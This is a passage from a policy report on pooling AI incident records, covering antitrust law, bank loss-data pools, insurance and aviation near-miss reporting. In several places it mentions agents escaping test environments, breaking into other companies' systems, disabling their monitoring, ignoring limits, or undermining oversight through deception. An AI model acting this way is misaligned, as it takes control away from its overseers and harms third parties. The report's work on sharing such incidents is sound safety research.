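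Companies can still lose under that rule. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had asked each other for the latest prices quoted to particular customers. The Supreme Court found a violation even though the companies had not agreed to charge the same prices. The 18 companies sold about 90% of the boxes in the region, their boxes were much alike, and the exchange had kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have.

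In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a case about plasterboard makers who had checked prices with each other, the Court said that such exchanges do not always harm competition. The most important factors are the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged, and sharing current prices carries the greatest risk.

A federal appeals court applied these ideas to wages in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). Fourteen oil companies had used a consultant to pool pay data on their professional staff, and an employee sued. The court let the case go ahead after considering how recent and specific the data were, whether the public could see them, and whether the companies met to discuss them. The companies had shared current pay and future salary budgets, so using a consultant did not protect them. American Action Forum describes a more recent case against Agri Stats, which collected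 data from meat producers. The Justice Department alleged that Agri Stats' reports helped the producers raise prices and reduce output, and the two sides settled.

Most of these considerations favour a pool of AI incidents. A report that an agent deleted a customer's files last spring contains no price, and customers benefit if other developers prevent the same failure. The main difficulty is that a few companies make most of the leading models, so judges would probably examine a pool of AI developers more closely than one with hundreds of small members.

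Safety does not excuse an agreement that restrains competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because, under the rule of reason, courts judge whether a restraint helps or harms competition, and defendants cannot argue that competition itself is dangerous. This matters much more for an agreement to delay releasing a model than for a shared list of failures.

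### The agencies' withdrawn guidance

Until 2023, companies had a rule of thumb for sharing data with competitors. It came from a "safety zone" that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, had described for surveys of prices and costs in health care. Companies in other industries treated it as applying to them too, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). To fall within it, a survey had to be run by a third party, and the data shared had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than 25% of it.

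The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. The test is still a useful guide for AI, but it is demanding because the agencies wrote it for prices and wages. A pool of five developers passes only if they are of similar size. If the largest supplies 25% of the data, the other four must average nearly 19% each. A pool that includes a developer with half of all agent runs would fail however many small companies joined.

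In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Their joint statement, as quoted by American Action Forum, said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and failed to address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. Under the guidelines, the agencies had presumed a collaboration lawful if its members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that limit, so they mainly lost an explanation of how the agencies would analyse their plans.

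The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026, when the FTC asked for comments on topics including information and data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The revision was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI safety cooperation, but many wanted guidance.

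### What developers can use now

The nearest thing to an exemption is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange technical signs of cyber threats, or measures to defend against them, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC had already said that they did not regard antitrust law as a roadblock to legitimate sharing of this kind. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but that it made companies far more certain of it.

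That certainty has weakened. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025, as the American Public Power Association noted, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions. One of them, described in Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, was retroactive. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a further stopgap keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026. Industry groups want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the impasse to Senator Rand Paul's insistence on adding a provision about speech.

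Even when in force, the law covers only part of what a pool would need. It may well cover the technical details of how an agent broke into another company's server, but an agent's unauthorised payment may involve no cyber threat to report. Felstead sees some merit in applying the existing wording to research shared between AI developers, but he recommends an express clause because it is uncertain whether that wording applies.

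The Frontier Model Forum runs the industry's channel for sharing risk information. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share this information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three of the members were also using the Forum to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs.

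The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, said in testimony quoted by Just Security that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members.

Developers who want more assurance can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed project. According to ProMarket, a letter makes later enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue. In a close precedent from 2014, the department said it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform on which companies could anonymously share reports of cyber incidents.

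Just Security objects that letters often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. The delay is acceptable for a pool, because its format and rules would stay much the same for years. The agencies can also move faster when they want to. Pillsbury notes that their joint statement during the COVID-19 pandemic recognised that competitors might need to cooperate to protect public health. The agencies also promised to answer requests about such projects within seven days.

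The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could also reduce the antitrust risk of sharing incident data. According to Felstead, it guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover. Its definition of a venture includes collecting and exchanging research information, so a formal incident pool might qualify, although an agreement to restrict output would not.

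### The 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a broader exemption in July 2026, with a companion bill in the House. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange information about six kinds of AI security risk. One is the potential for an AI system to substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including through deceptive or unauthorised activity. This description fits many control incidents, and the word "potential" should extend it to near misses. An AI note-taking tool that invents a patient's drug use would probably fall outside the bill, because that is a safety failure but hardly a security risk.

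A company would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such risks, and no more than an insubstantial part of the activity could serve any other purpose. A pool that also helped insurers to price AI cover could have difficulty meeting this condition. Any company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The exemption would also be an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove that it met the conditions.

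The bill would not allow companies to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or exchange price or cost information on the pretext of sharing information about risks. The 2015 cybersecurity law has similar exclusions, but it also does not allow companies to exchange customer lists or information about future competitive planning. Leaving those two exclusions out of the new bill is a weakness, at least for a pool of past incidents, which requires neither kind of information.

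A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. The department could seek an injunction if the agreement was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Google supported the bill in the announcement from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no action after the House version was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

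Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to report, as the states did with insurers. A developer that sends records to a regulator because a statute requires it to has not made an agreement with its competitors. The regulator or collecting body would still need to be careful about what it sent back to developers.

### European rules

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can justify such an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate it.

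European insurers used to have a special exemption from competition law for joint statistics on past claims, provided that the figures did not identify individual insurers or include their expenses and profits. The European Commission let the exemption expire in March 2017. Insurers can still pool claims data, but they must now judge for themselves whether their arrangements meet the general competition rules. This suggests that companies can keep pooling data on past failures without a special exemption, at least in an industry with experience of doing so.

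The Commission has also penalised companies for technical cooperation that restricted competition. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

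Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that Europe's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

### Sorting the data by risk

The cases suggest a rough ranking of what AI developers might put in a pool. The ratings assume that developers send their data to an independent collecting body and do not meet to discuss each other's figures.

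| Data | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents and near misses, combined across developers | Lower | They describe completed events and reveal no company's plans |
| Technical causes and fixes already in use | Lower | They help competitors make safer products |
| Number of agent runs at each developer | Medium | It is close to a sales figure |
| Name of the model involved | Medium, or higher before release | It can reveal what a competitor is about to sell |
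| Names of affected customers | Higher | Competitors could use them to divide up the market |
| Computing capacity, current or planned | Higher | It indicates how much a competitor can produce |
| Future release dates | Higher | Developers could use them to avoid competing head-on |
| Prices and running costs | Higher | They make it easier to coordinate prices |
| Agreements to delay a model | Highest | They restrict output directly |

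The number of agent runs is the hardest item to share, because a pool needs it to calculate rates, but publishing it can reveal one developer's runs to another. If only two developers contribute and the collecting body publishes a total of 50 million runs, each can subtract its own runs to find the other's. Even if the body leaves out the total, readers can calculate it from the number of incidents and the rate, since five incidents at a rate of one per million imply five million runs. The body could keep each developer's count confidential and publish only combined figures, in broad ranges and after a delay, once enough developers have joined.

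Reports about unreleased models need similar care. A record that an agent escaped its test environment on 3 March could reveal to competitors that a new model had reached testing. The collecting body needs to know which model was involved, but competitors can learn most of what they need from a description of the failure and its cause.

### Obstacle or excuse?

The argument that antitrust is a real obstacle rests largely on lawyers' caution. Just Security reports that developers' employees often cite their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. Felstead gives the example of a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only publicly released models, possibly for this reason. A company acting lawfully could still decide that proving it in court would cost too much.

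AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a private lawsuit in September accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit concerns an alleged slowdown and does not address whether developers may share incident records. A cautious lawyer might still advise against any new joint project while the suit continues.

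Much of the evidence for this view comes from interested parties. The companies would benefit from an exemption, and the Just Security article was written by people who helped develop the legislative proposal behind the bill. Their best examples also involve coordinated action, such as limiting access to new models, which is much harder to defend legally than pooling data on past failures.

Sceptics think the companies want protection from competition. Soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals slow down together, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion. He was concerned that companies were also asking for regulations that would make it harder for new competitors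 to enter. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the technology. The carmakers settled without a trial. The case lends the sceptics some support, since it is a reason to distrust joint decisions about when to release a technology, but it is only a weak reason to oppose a shared record of what has already gone wrong.

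A less cynical version of the excuse view is that developers overestimate the legal danger. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. This seems right for incident records. A formal pool that is run by an independent body and excludes prices and release plans looks more like TruSTAR than like the box makers' exchange of quotes, and its organisers could ask for a business review letter before starting.

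Liability may deter developers from sharing their records more than antitrust does. McGregor gave it as the main reason for their reluctance, and the Schiff-Banks bill would do little about it. The bill would keep companies' notices of planned delays from the public, but it has no rule against using shared incident reports as evidence in court.

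## Pools without compulsion: bank losses, cyber claims and AI claims

Banks have as much reason as AI developers to worry that a written account of a failure will end up in court. Even so, 79 of them share records of their losses through ORX, a member-owned, not-for-profit association, though no law requires it. Insurers have had much less success pooling claims from cyberattacks and have hardly started pooling claims that involve AI.

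### How banks pool their losses

ORX collects data on *operational losses*, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. These include fraud, fines and payments to the wrong account, but not normally loans that borrowers can't repay. ORX started in 2002. According to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*, its membership tripled to 36 institutions in the first five years, and its database reached 63,554 events. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,292,110 events in the database and €674 billion of gross losses.

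*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) set out the rules that members had to follow. A bank reported every loss of €20,000 or more. It also resubmitted its whole loss history each quarter, so it could correct old records. Each record gave the dates when the event happened, when the bank discovered it and when the loss entered the accounts, along with the country, business line, product, process and event type. For losses of at least €10 million, the bank added one to three alleged causes and details about the dispute, such as the type of claimant.

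The seven broad event types describe what happened and leave the cause to other fields. An AI failure could end up under any of them, as these invented examples show:

| ORX event type | An AI loss that could end up there |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | An employee uses a chatbot to forge approvals |
| External fraud | A faked video call persuades a clerk to send money |
| Employee practices and workplace safety | A hiring model discriminates against older applicants |
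| Clients, products and business practices | A chatbot recommends an unsuitable investment |
| Disasters and public safety | A security robot injures a visitor |
| Technology and infrastructure failures | A model goes offline and payments stop |
| Execution, delivery and process management | An agent enters the same payment twice |

The reporting trigger is unusually clear because a loss counts only once the bank has recognised it in its accounts. Nobody has to judge whether an event was "significant", as the federal definition of a control incident requires. But the pool contains almost no near misses. If a bank sends €5 million to the wrong company, records the outstanding amount in a temporary account and recovers all of it, it reports nothing. It also reports nothing if its cash machines fail for a weekend and it only misses out on fees.

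ORX also had rules for counting a failure that recurs. Under the 2011 rules, losses with the same underlying cause were one event. If one wrong piece of reference data led a bank to misprice a thousand trades, the bank reported one event with the total loss, but separate mistakes by one careless employee were separate events. Laycock gives the example of a disease outbreak in Hong Kong that costs a bank €1,155,000 across three business lines and its head office. The bank sends four linked records, which users can combine into one event or analyse by business line.

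The same rule would suit AI quite well. If a fault in one version of a model deleted files for 3,000 customers, the pool could record one event with 3,000 linked losses. But somebody would first have to establish that the losses had a common cause, which is harder with a neural network than with a wrong number in a spreadsheet.

Banks report their gross income in each business line as a measure of exposure, so that a member can compare losses per €100 of income. A bank that leaves out its US losses must also leave out its US income. Income is a crude measure of how many things could go wrong, but banks already calculate it and it isn't very secret. AI developers would find it harder to share how many agent runs they have.

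### What members get, and who can recognise whom

The main incentive is a *give-to-get* rule. Only members can use the detailed loss data, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*, and Laycock's standards required every member to contribute. Outsiders can buy a report of the combined results but can't download individual events.

ORX hides the source of each record in several ways. Banks report the country of a loss, but other members see only a region. In 2011 the accounting firm PwC acted as an intermediary between ORX and the banks. When ORX found something odd in a record, it asked PwC to contact the bank and pass back the answer. New members submitted their past losses only in special rounds with at least four banks, because other members could have traced the new records to a bank that submitted alone. A bank that left could not withdraw its data, partly because removing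 the records would have revealed which ones belonged to it.

These measures work for a €60,000 card fraud but can't do much for a famous loss. In January 2008 Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. A record of a loss that size, classed as internal fraud in a European trading business, could hardly belong to any other bank. In such a case, most of the damage to the bank's reputation has already happened, but the record may still reveal causes the bank hasn't admitted publicly.

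AI developers would be in this position much more often. A bank reading an anonymous record in a pool of 79 has 78 possible sources to consider, while a developer in a pool of five has only four. If the record describes agents breaking out of a test and into another company's systems, anyone who reads the news may recognize the developer immediately. Requiring at least four new contributors at a time would also offer almost no protection if there were only five developers to recruit. So an AI pool could probably give its members only descriptions of the failures and their causes, rather than individual records of serious incidents, as ORX does.

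ORX addressed the fear of lawsuits by letting a bank withhold the amount it had set aside for a legal case until the case settled, since the other side might otherwise obtain the figure through the courts. A bank could not withhold an amount it had already published. Allowing this delay kept banks in the pool, but data on some of the largest losses arrived late.

### The part played by capital rules

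Bank regulators had given banks a strong reason to want a good database, so ORX does not show that competitors will pool their failures just because someone builds one.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, defined operational risk in January 2001, a year before ORX began. Under its Basel II rules of 2004, banks had to hold capital against operational losses, and large banks could use their own models to work out how much. The models had to use external data as well as the bank's own, because even a large bank has few records of the most severe losses. Laycock's list of what members do with ORX data begins with capital calculations.

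That reason mostly no longer applies in Europe. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains in its *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025) that the EU has replaced all earlier methods, including banks' own models, with one formula based on the volume of a bank's business. The international version also includes a multiplier based on past losses, but the EU has set it to 1, so heavy losses don't raise a bank's capital requirement. This removes one incentive for banks to leave losses out of their records.

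Banks still belong to ORX, which suggests that they find the data useful for other things. They use it to compare themselves with their peers and to test their assumptions about rare events. But EU law also makes membership easier. A bank with a "business indicator" (a measure of size) above €750 million must keep ten years of data on losses over a threshold, normally €20,000, and classify them in a common way. Sending the data to ORX then takes little extra work.

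Supervisors now want the individual records too. Under the EBA's *Consultation Paper on Revisions to the ITS on supervisory reporting*, these banks would report each loss twice a year, starting with data as of 31 December 2027. The EBA chose this over the present system of totals because its new classification has 26 detailed categories and 15 extra labels, and tables covering all the breakdowns would have become huge. Insurance statistical plans involve the same choice between transaction and summary reporting. The data would go to supervisors and not to competing banks.

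An AI pool would have neither of these supports. No rule makes a developer's costs depend on what happened at other developers, and developers don't already keep comparable records for a regulator. A duty to keep internal records in a common format might help a voluntary pool more than another invitation to share.

### Biases in the bank data

Even with good rules, a pool misleads people who read it carelessly, partly because it leaves out losses below the reporting threshold. Suppose a bank has 100 losses of €5,000 and ten of €100,000. Its average loss is about €13,600, but the pool receives only the ten large losses, which average €100,000. Baud, Frachot and Roncalli, researchers at the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, warned in 2002 that a bank will overestimate its risk if it mixes such data with its own without correcting for the threshold.

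Databases built from press reports have a worse version of this problem, because the larger a loss is, the more likely it is to become public. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tried to correct for this in the early 2000s by estimating how the chance of publicity rises with size. Users at least know which losses a fixed threshold excludes, but they have to guess which ones are missing from press reports. The public AI databases have the same weakness.

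ORX's members are also not a random sample of banks. They chose to join, they tend to be large, and they had to meet quality standards first. New members could leave out activities for which their data weren't good enough. If those were also the badly run activities, the pool would look better than the industry.

### Cyber insurance: the pool that came late

Cyber insurers needed shared data at least as much as banks did, because they were insuring a new and fast-changing risk and most had few claims.

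In 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security, which had been meeting with insurers for two years, took up the idea of a repository to which companies would report cyber incidents anonymously. The next year a working group of insurers, corporate security chiefs and academics proposed 16 categories of data, including the type of incident, its severity and cost, its causes and the security controls that had failed. The group also listed reasons companies might not take part. Companies feared that they would be identified, that someone would break into the repository or that their data would help competitors, and they weren't sure they would get anything useful back. The department held a public workshop in April 2016 but never opened the repository.

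State regulators made reporting compulsory but asked for much less information. Since the 2015 accounts, insurers have had to file a cyber supplement with their annual statements, showing how many policies they sold, their premiums, their claims and what those claims cost. Regulators can use it to see how large the market is and whether it makes money, but it doesn't record which attacks or failed controls led to the claims.

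Seven insurers, including AIG, Beazley, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to combine their data on cyber risk. This pooling was voluntary, but insurers had been selling cyber policies since the late 1990s, and the founders acted only after a wave of ransomware had made the business much less profitable.

One reason for the delay is that large insurers have the least to gain from pooling. Suppose one insurer has 600 cyber claims and ten smaller competitors have 50 each. Under the usual standard of 1,082 claims for full credibility, the large insurer's Z is about 0.74 and each small insurer's is about 0.21. If they pool their data, all of them get a Z of 1. The large insurer has then supplied more than half the claims, improved its own estimates somewhat, and helped ten competitors to price as well as it does. A give-to-get rule doesn't help much here, because the insurer with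 the most claims to contribute can manage without the pooled data.

Insurers could also copy each other's prices instead of pooling data. In a 2019 study of cyber insurers' filings with state regulators, Romanosky and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found that some insurers had based their prices on those of competitors. Copying costs less than collecting data, but it doesn't make prices more accurate if the competitor's prices were guesses.

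Insurers do share other kinds of data, which supports this explanation. According to ORX's *Global Insurance Loss Data Service*, more than 20 insurers have joined a pool, begun in 2015, of operational losses from their own frauds, fines and system failures. These losses embarrass the company, but insurers guard them less closely than claims data because competitors can't use them to price policies. Banks even exchange details of cyber events through ORX. Its *Cyber Operational Risk Reporting Standards* has codes for the attacker, the type of attack and the controls that failed, which is close to what the government's repository would have collected.

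AI developers' incident records are probably more like the banks' losses than the insurers' claims, because few customers choose a model for the quality of its developer's records of past failures. The comparison is less reassuring for records that show how to train a safer model, since developers do compete on safety.

### AI losses inside other policies

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover the losses it causes. Insurers call this *silent coverage*, and many now want to end it. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. One removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The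 third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. But insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions that regulators approve. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it.

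Exclusions could make the data worse. If a policy doesn't mention AI, neither the insurer nor the customer has much reason to establish whether AI caused a loss. If the policy excludes AI, the insurer saves money by proving that AI caused the loss, and the customer gains by denying it. When the insurer wins, it pays nothing, and statistical plans mostly leave out claims that close without payment. A policy that expressly covers AI has the opposite effect, because the insurer sets the price by asking what AI systems the customer uses, and the customer's answers could become class codes and exposure figures. Such policies exist, but CSIS says their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

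AI losses are currently hard to find, even when insurers pay them. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a copy of a press release from the insurer Allianz Commercial, says current claims data would not put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Business leaders ranked AI second among their worries in the company's 2026 survey. Allianz attributes some of this gap to insurers recording AI losses under cyber, product liability, crime, or *directors' and officers'* insurance, which pays when investors or others sue a company's managers.

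Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists scenarios that show how this happens. If AI gives a client bad advice, the claim goes to professional liability insurance. If managers rely on an incorrect AI analysis and the share price falls, investors' claims go to directors' and officers' insurance. Either claim can be recorded without any mention of AI.

Allianz sorts AI losses into four groups. In a *direct* loss, the system itself causes the harm. Hinton (2026), *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, gives the example of a truck whose driver-assistance system allegedly failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot. In an *AI-related* loss, AI is an important factor in a wider problem, such as a company exaggerating its AI abilities to investors. In an *AI-accelerated* loss, criminals use AI, for instance to fake a video call. In an *AI-dependency* loss, something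 else fails first. One large retailer used AI for forecasting, stock and warehouse work on a platform that went down in a cyber-related outage. Its distribution centres switched to paper and sent out the wrong products. Allianz's Michael Daum thinks dependence on AI contributed more to such losses than the outage did.

These groups are useful for an insurer but too broad for someone looking for misalignment. The retailer's AI, for example, had done nothing wrong. Only some direct losses would qualify as misalignment, and that category puts a wrong answer together with an agent that ignored its limits.

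The size of the hidden losses is also uncertain. Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", but Allianz's *AI Risk* also quotes him as saying AI's involvement is often hard to prove. Allianz sells insurance and advice on risk, so it benefits if customers think the danger is larger than it looks. Its release also cites a rise in incidents recorded by MIT, from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Those figures come from press reports and aren't adjusted for the growth in AI use.

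### Would an AI code help?

No US statistical plan appears to have a cause-of-loss code for AI. Hinton reports that Allianz believes most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims, and that Allianz is developing its own classification by cause for all lines of insurance.

Adding a code for AI involvement would be easier than knowing when to apply it. When insurers began to mark COVID-19 claims, a test could show who had the disease. But an employee who handles a claim over a bad contract may not know that someone drafted it with a chatbot, and the customer may not know either. Hinton describes staff who use public AI tools without permission or documentation. A code that depends on knowing AI was used will miss many cases, and the number of marked claims could rise simply because claims staff get better at asking about it.

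A single cause code also forces a choice where two answers are correct. If a shop's facial recognition system violates customers' privacy, the claim is about both AI and privacy. Banks have had this problem with other risks and have started to use *flags*, labels added to a record without changing its main category. ORX gives the example of a fraud that also involved a cyber incident or an outside supplier. In the EBA's version, a loss can have several flags, and the flags don't have to cover every kind of event. WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* reports that experts think this could help banks track AI losses.

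A flag for AI involvement would suit insurance claims better than a new cause of loss. If a fire started in an oven controlled by an AI system, the claim would still list fire as the cause, and the flag would show that an AI system was involved. The flag would need at least three values (yes, no and unknown) to be useful for studying AI failures, because a blank field would otherwise hide the cases that nobody had checked.

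### Two plans for better data

CSIS makes four recommendations. The first is a two-track AI incident database at NIST, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. CSIS calls this the cheapest of the four and says the others depend on it, because insurers can't set prices without knowing how often losses happen and how large they are. The second is for NAIC to convene a group of federal and state officials before today's exclusions become standard. The third is a federal backstop for AI catastrophes, which Congress would prepare now and introduce in stages. It would follow the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident. The fourth is for governments to license independent organisations that check companies' AI controls.

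CSIS would rely on government because it thinks the market has already failed with cyber insurance, which by its account took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers said about their security. It argues that insurers have the same problem with AI because they can't see which models a customer runs or whether the promised controls exist.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives insurers a larger role, proposing that they and reinsurers build a shared incident database similar to CyberAcuView. Reinsurers would encourage insurers to use the same classification. Insurers could also require a technical investigation before they settle a major claim. This requirement would be valuable because customers who want their claims paid have a reason to hand over the logs that public databases lack.

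They also ask governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, set up a voluntary anonymous database at NIST, and renew the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information for the long term. They suggest that regulators collect market figures such as the number of AI policies and their premiums. This collection would resemble the cyber supplement and have the same limits unless regulators also asked about causes.

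Trout and colleagues make a good argument that insurers might share AI data sooner than they shared cyber data. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in two years, so an insurer's old claims data soon lose their value and the insurer has less reason to keep them private. But the data also become less useful to everyone else, which weakens the case for paying to pool them. The argument works best for near misses and causes that an insurer can share within weeks, and is much weaker for settled claims, which accumulate slowly.

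Their historical examples are mixed evidence that insurers act voluntarily. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity. The Closed Claims Project, which used malpractice files to make anaesthesia safer, is a success for pooled claims data, but the anaesthetists' professional society started it. Insurers contributed by opening their files.

Experience with cyber claims suggests that insurers won't pool AI claims in time without pressure. Trout and colleagues partly concede this when they describe parts of their plan as public goods that need coordination across the industry. Reinsurers may be the most likely source of pressure other than the law. An insurer that needs reinsurance for its AI policies can't easily refuse to report in the reinsurer's format, and a reinsurer gains from better data on all the companies it covers.

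The authors' employers also have a stake in the plan. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which CSIS lists among the early specialist AI insurers. A new insurer with few claims of its own gains the most from other companies' data. Some co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic, and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. Their employers' stake is a reason to discount the forecast that AI coverage with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030. It matters less for the proposal to share data, because sharing would put the larger insurers among them at some disadvantage.

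A pool of insurance claims would also miss much of what happens at the developers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. If an agent disables its monitoring during a test and an engineer stops it, nobody files a claim, so insurers have no record to share.

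## Confidential near-miss reports in aviation and hospitals

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for sharing the details with other airlines.

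The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976 to collect reports of near misses, events that insurers and banks mostly leave out of their data. In aviation, an "accident" involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft, and an "incident" is less serious. Many aviation incidents are therefore near misses in the sense used here.

### From a pilot's form to a corrected chart

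In 2023, ASRS exposed a hazard involving a navigation beacon called Gipper. Controllers sometimes tell waiting pilots to circle near a beacon, and a chart shows which way to turn. The pilots' and controllers' charts for Gipper showed different turn directions, so a pilot who followed the chart correctly could turn the opposite way from what the controller expected.

Suppose a pilot notices this and fills in a report, online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. The analysts are retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with airlines or with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

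If the analysts see a hazard, they remove identifying details and send an alert to whoever can fix it. They reported the Gipper problem in a "For Your Information" notice, the less urgent of the two kinds of alert. ASRS can't order anyone to act, but an FAA office confirmed that the charts disagreed and expected to have them corrected by 5 October.

The analysts also match reports of the same event, so a close call reported by two pilots and a controller becomes one record. They pick some reports for full analysis, code them using standard categories, and may phone the reporter with questions. They return the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and remove anything else that could identify the people involved. After a final check, the coded report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

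Destroying the original report protects the pilot very well, but then nobody can go back to it with a new question. An AI reporting system would have to extract what matters from an agent's logs before destroying them, or keep the logs under some other legal protection.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days, and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Experts therefore have to read many reports for each hazard the system passes on.

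### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that the FAA will not seek the identity of anyone involved in a report, or use the report or anything derived from it to punish a violation of its rules. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends those reports to the FAA with the names still attached, and also sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

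The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and
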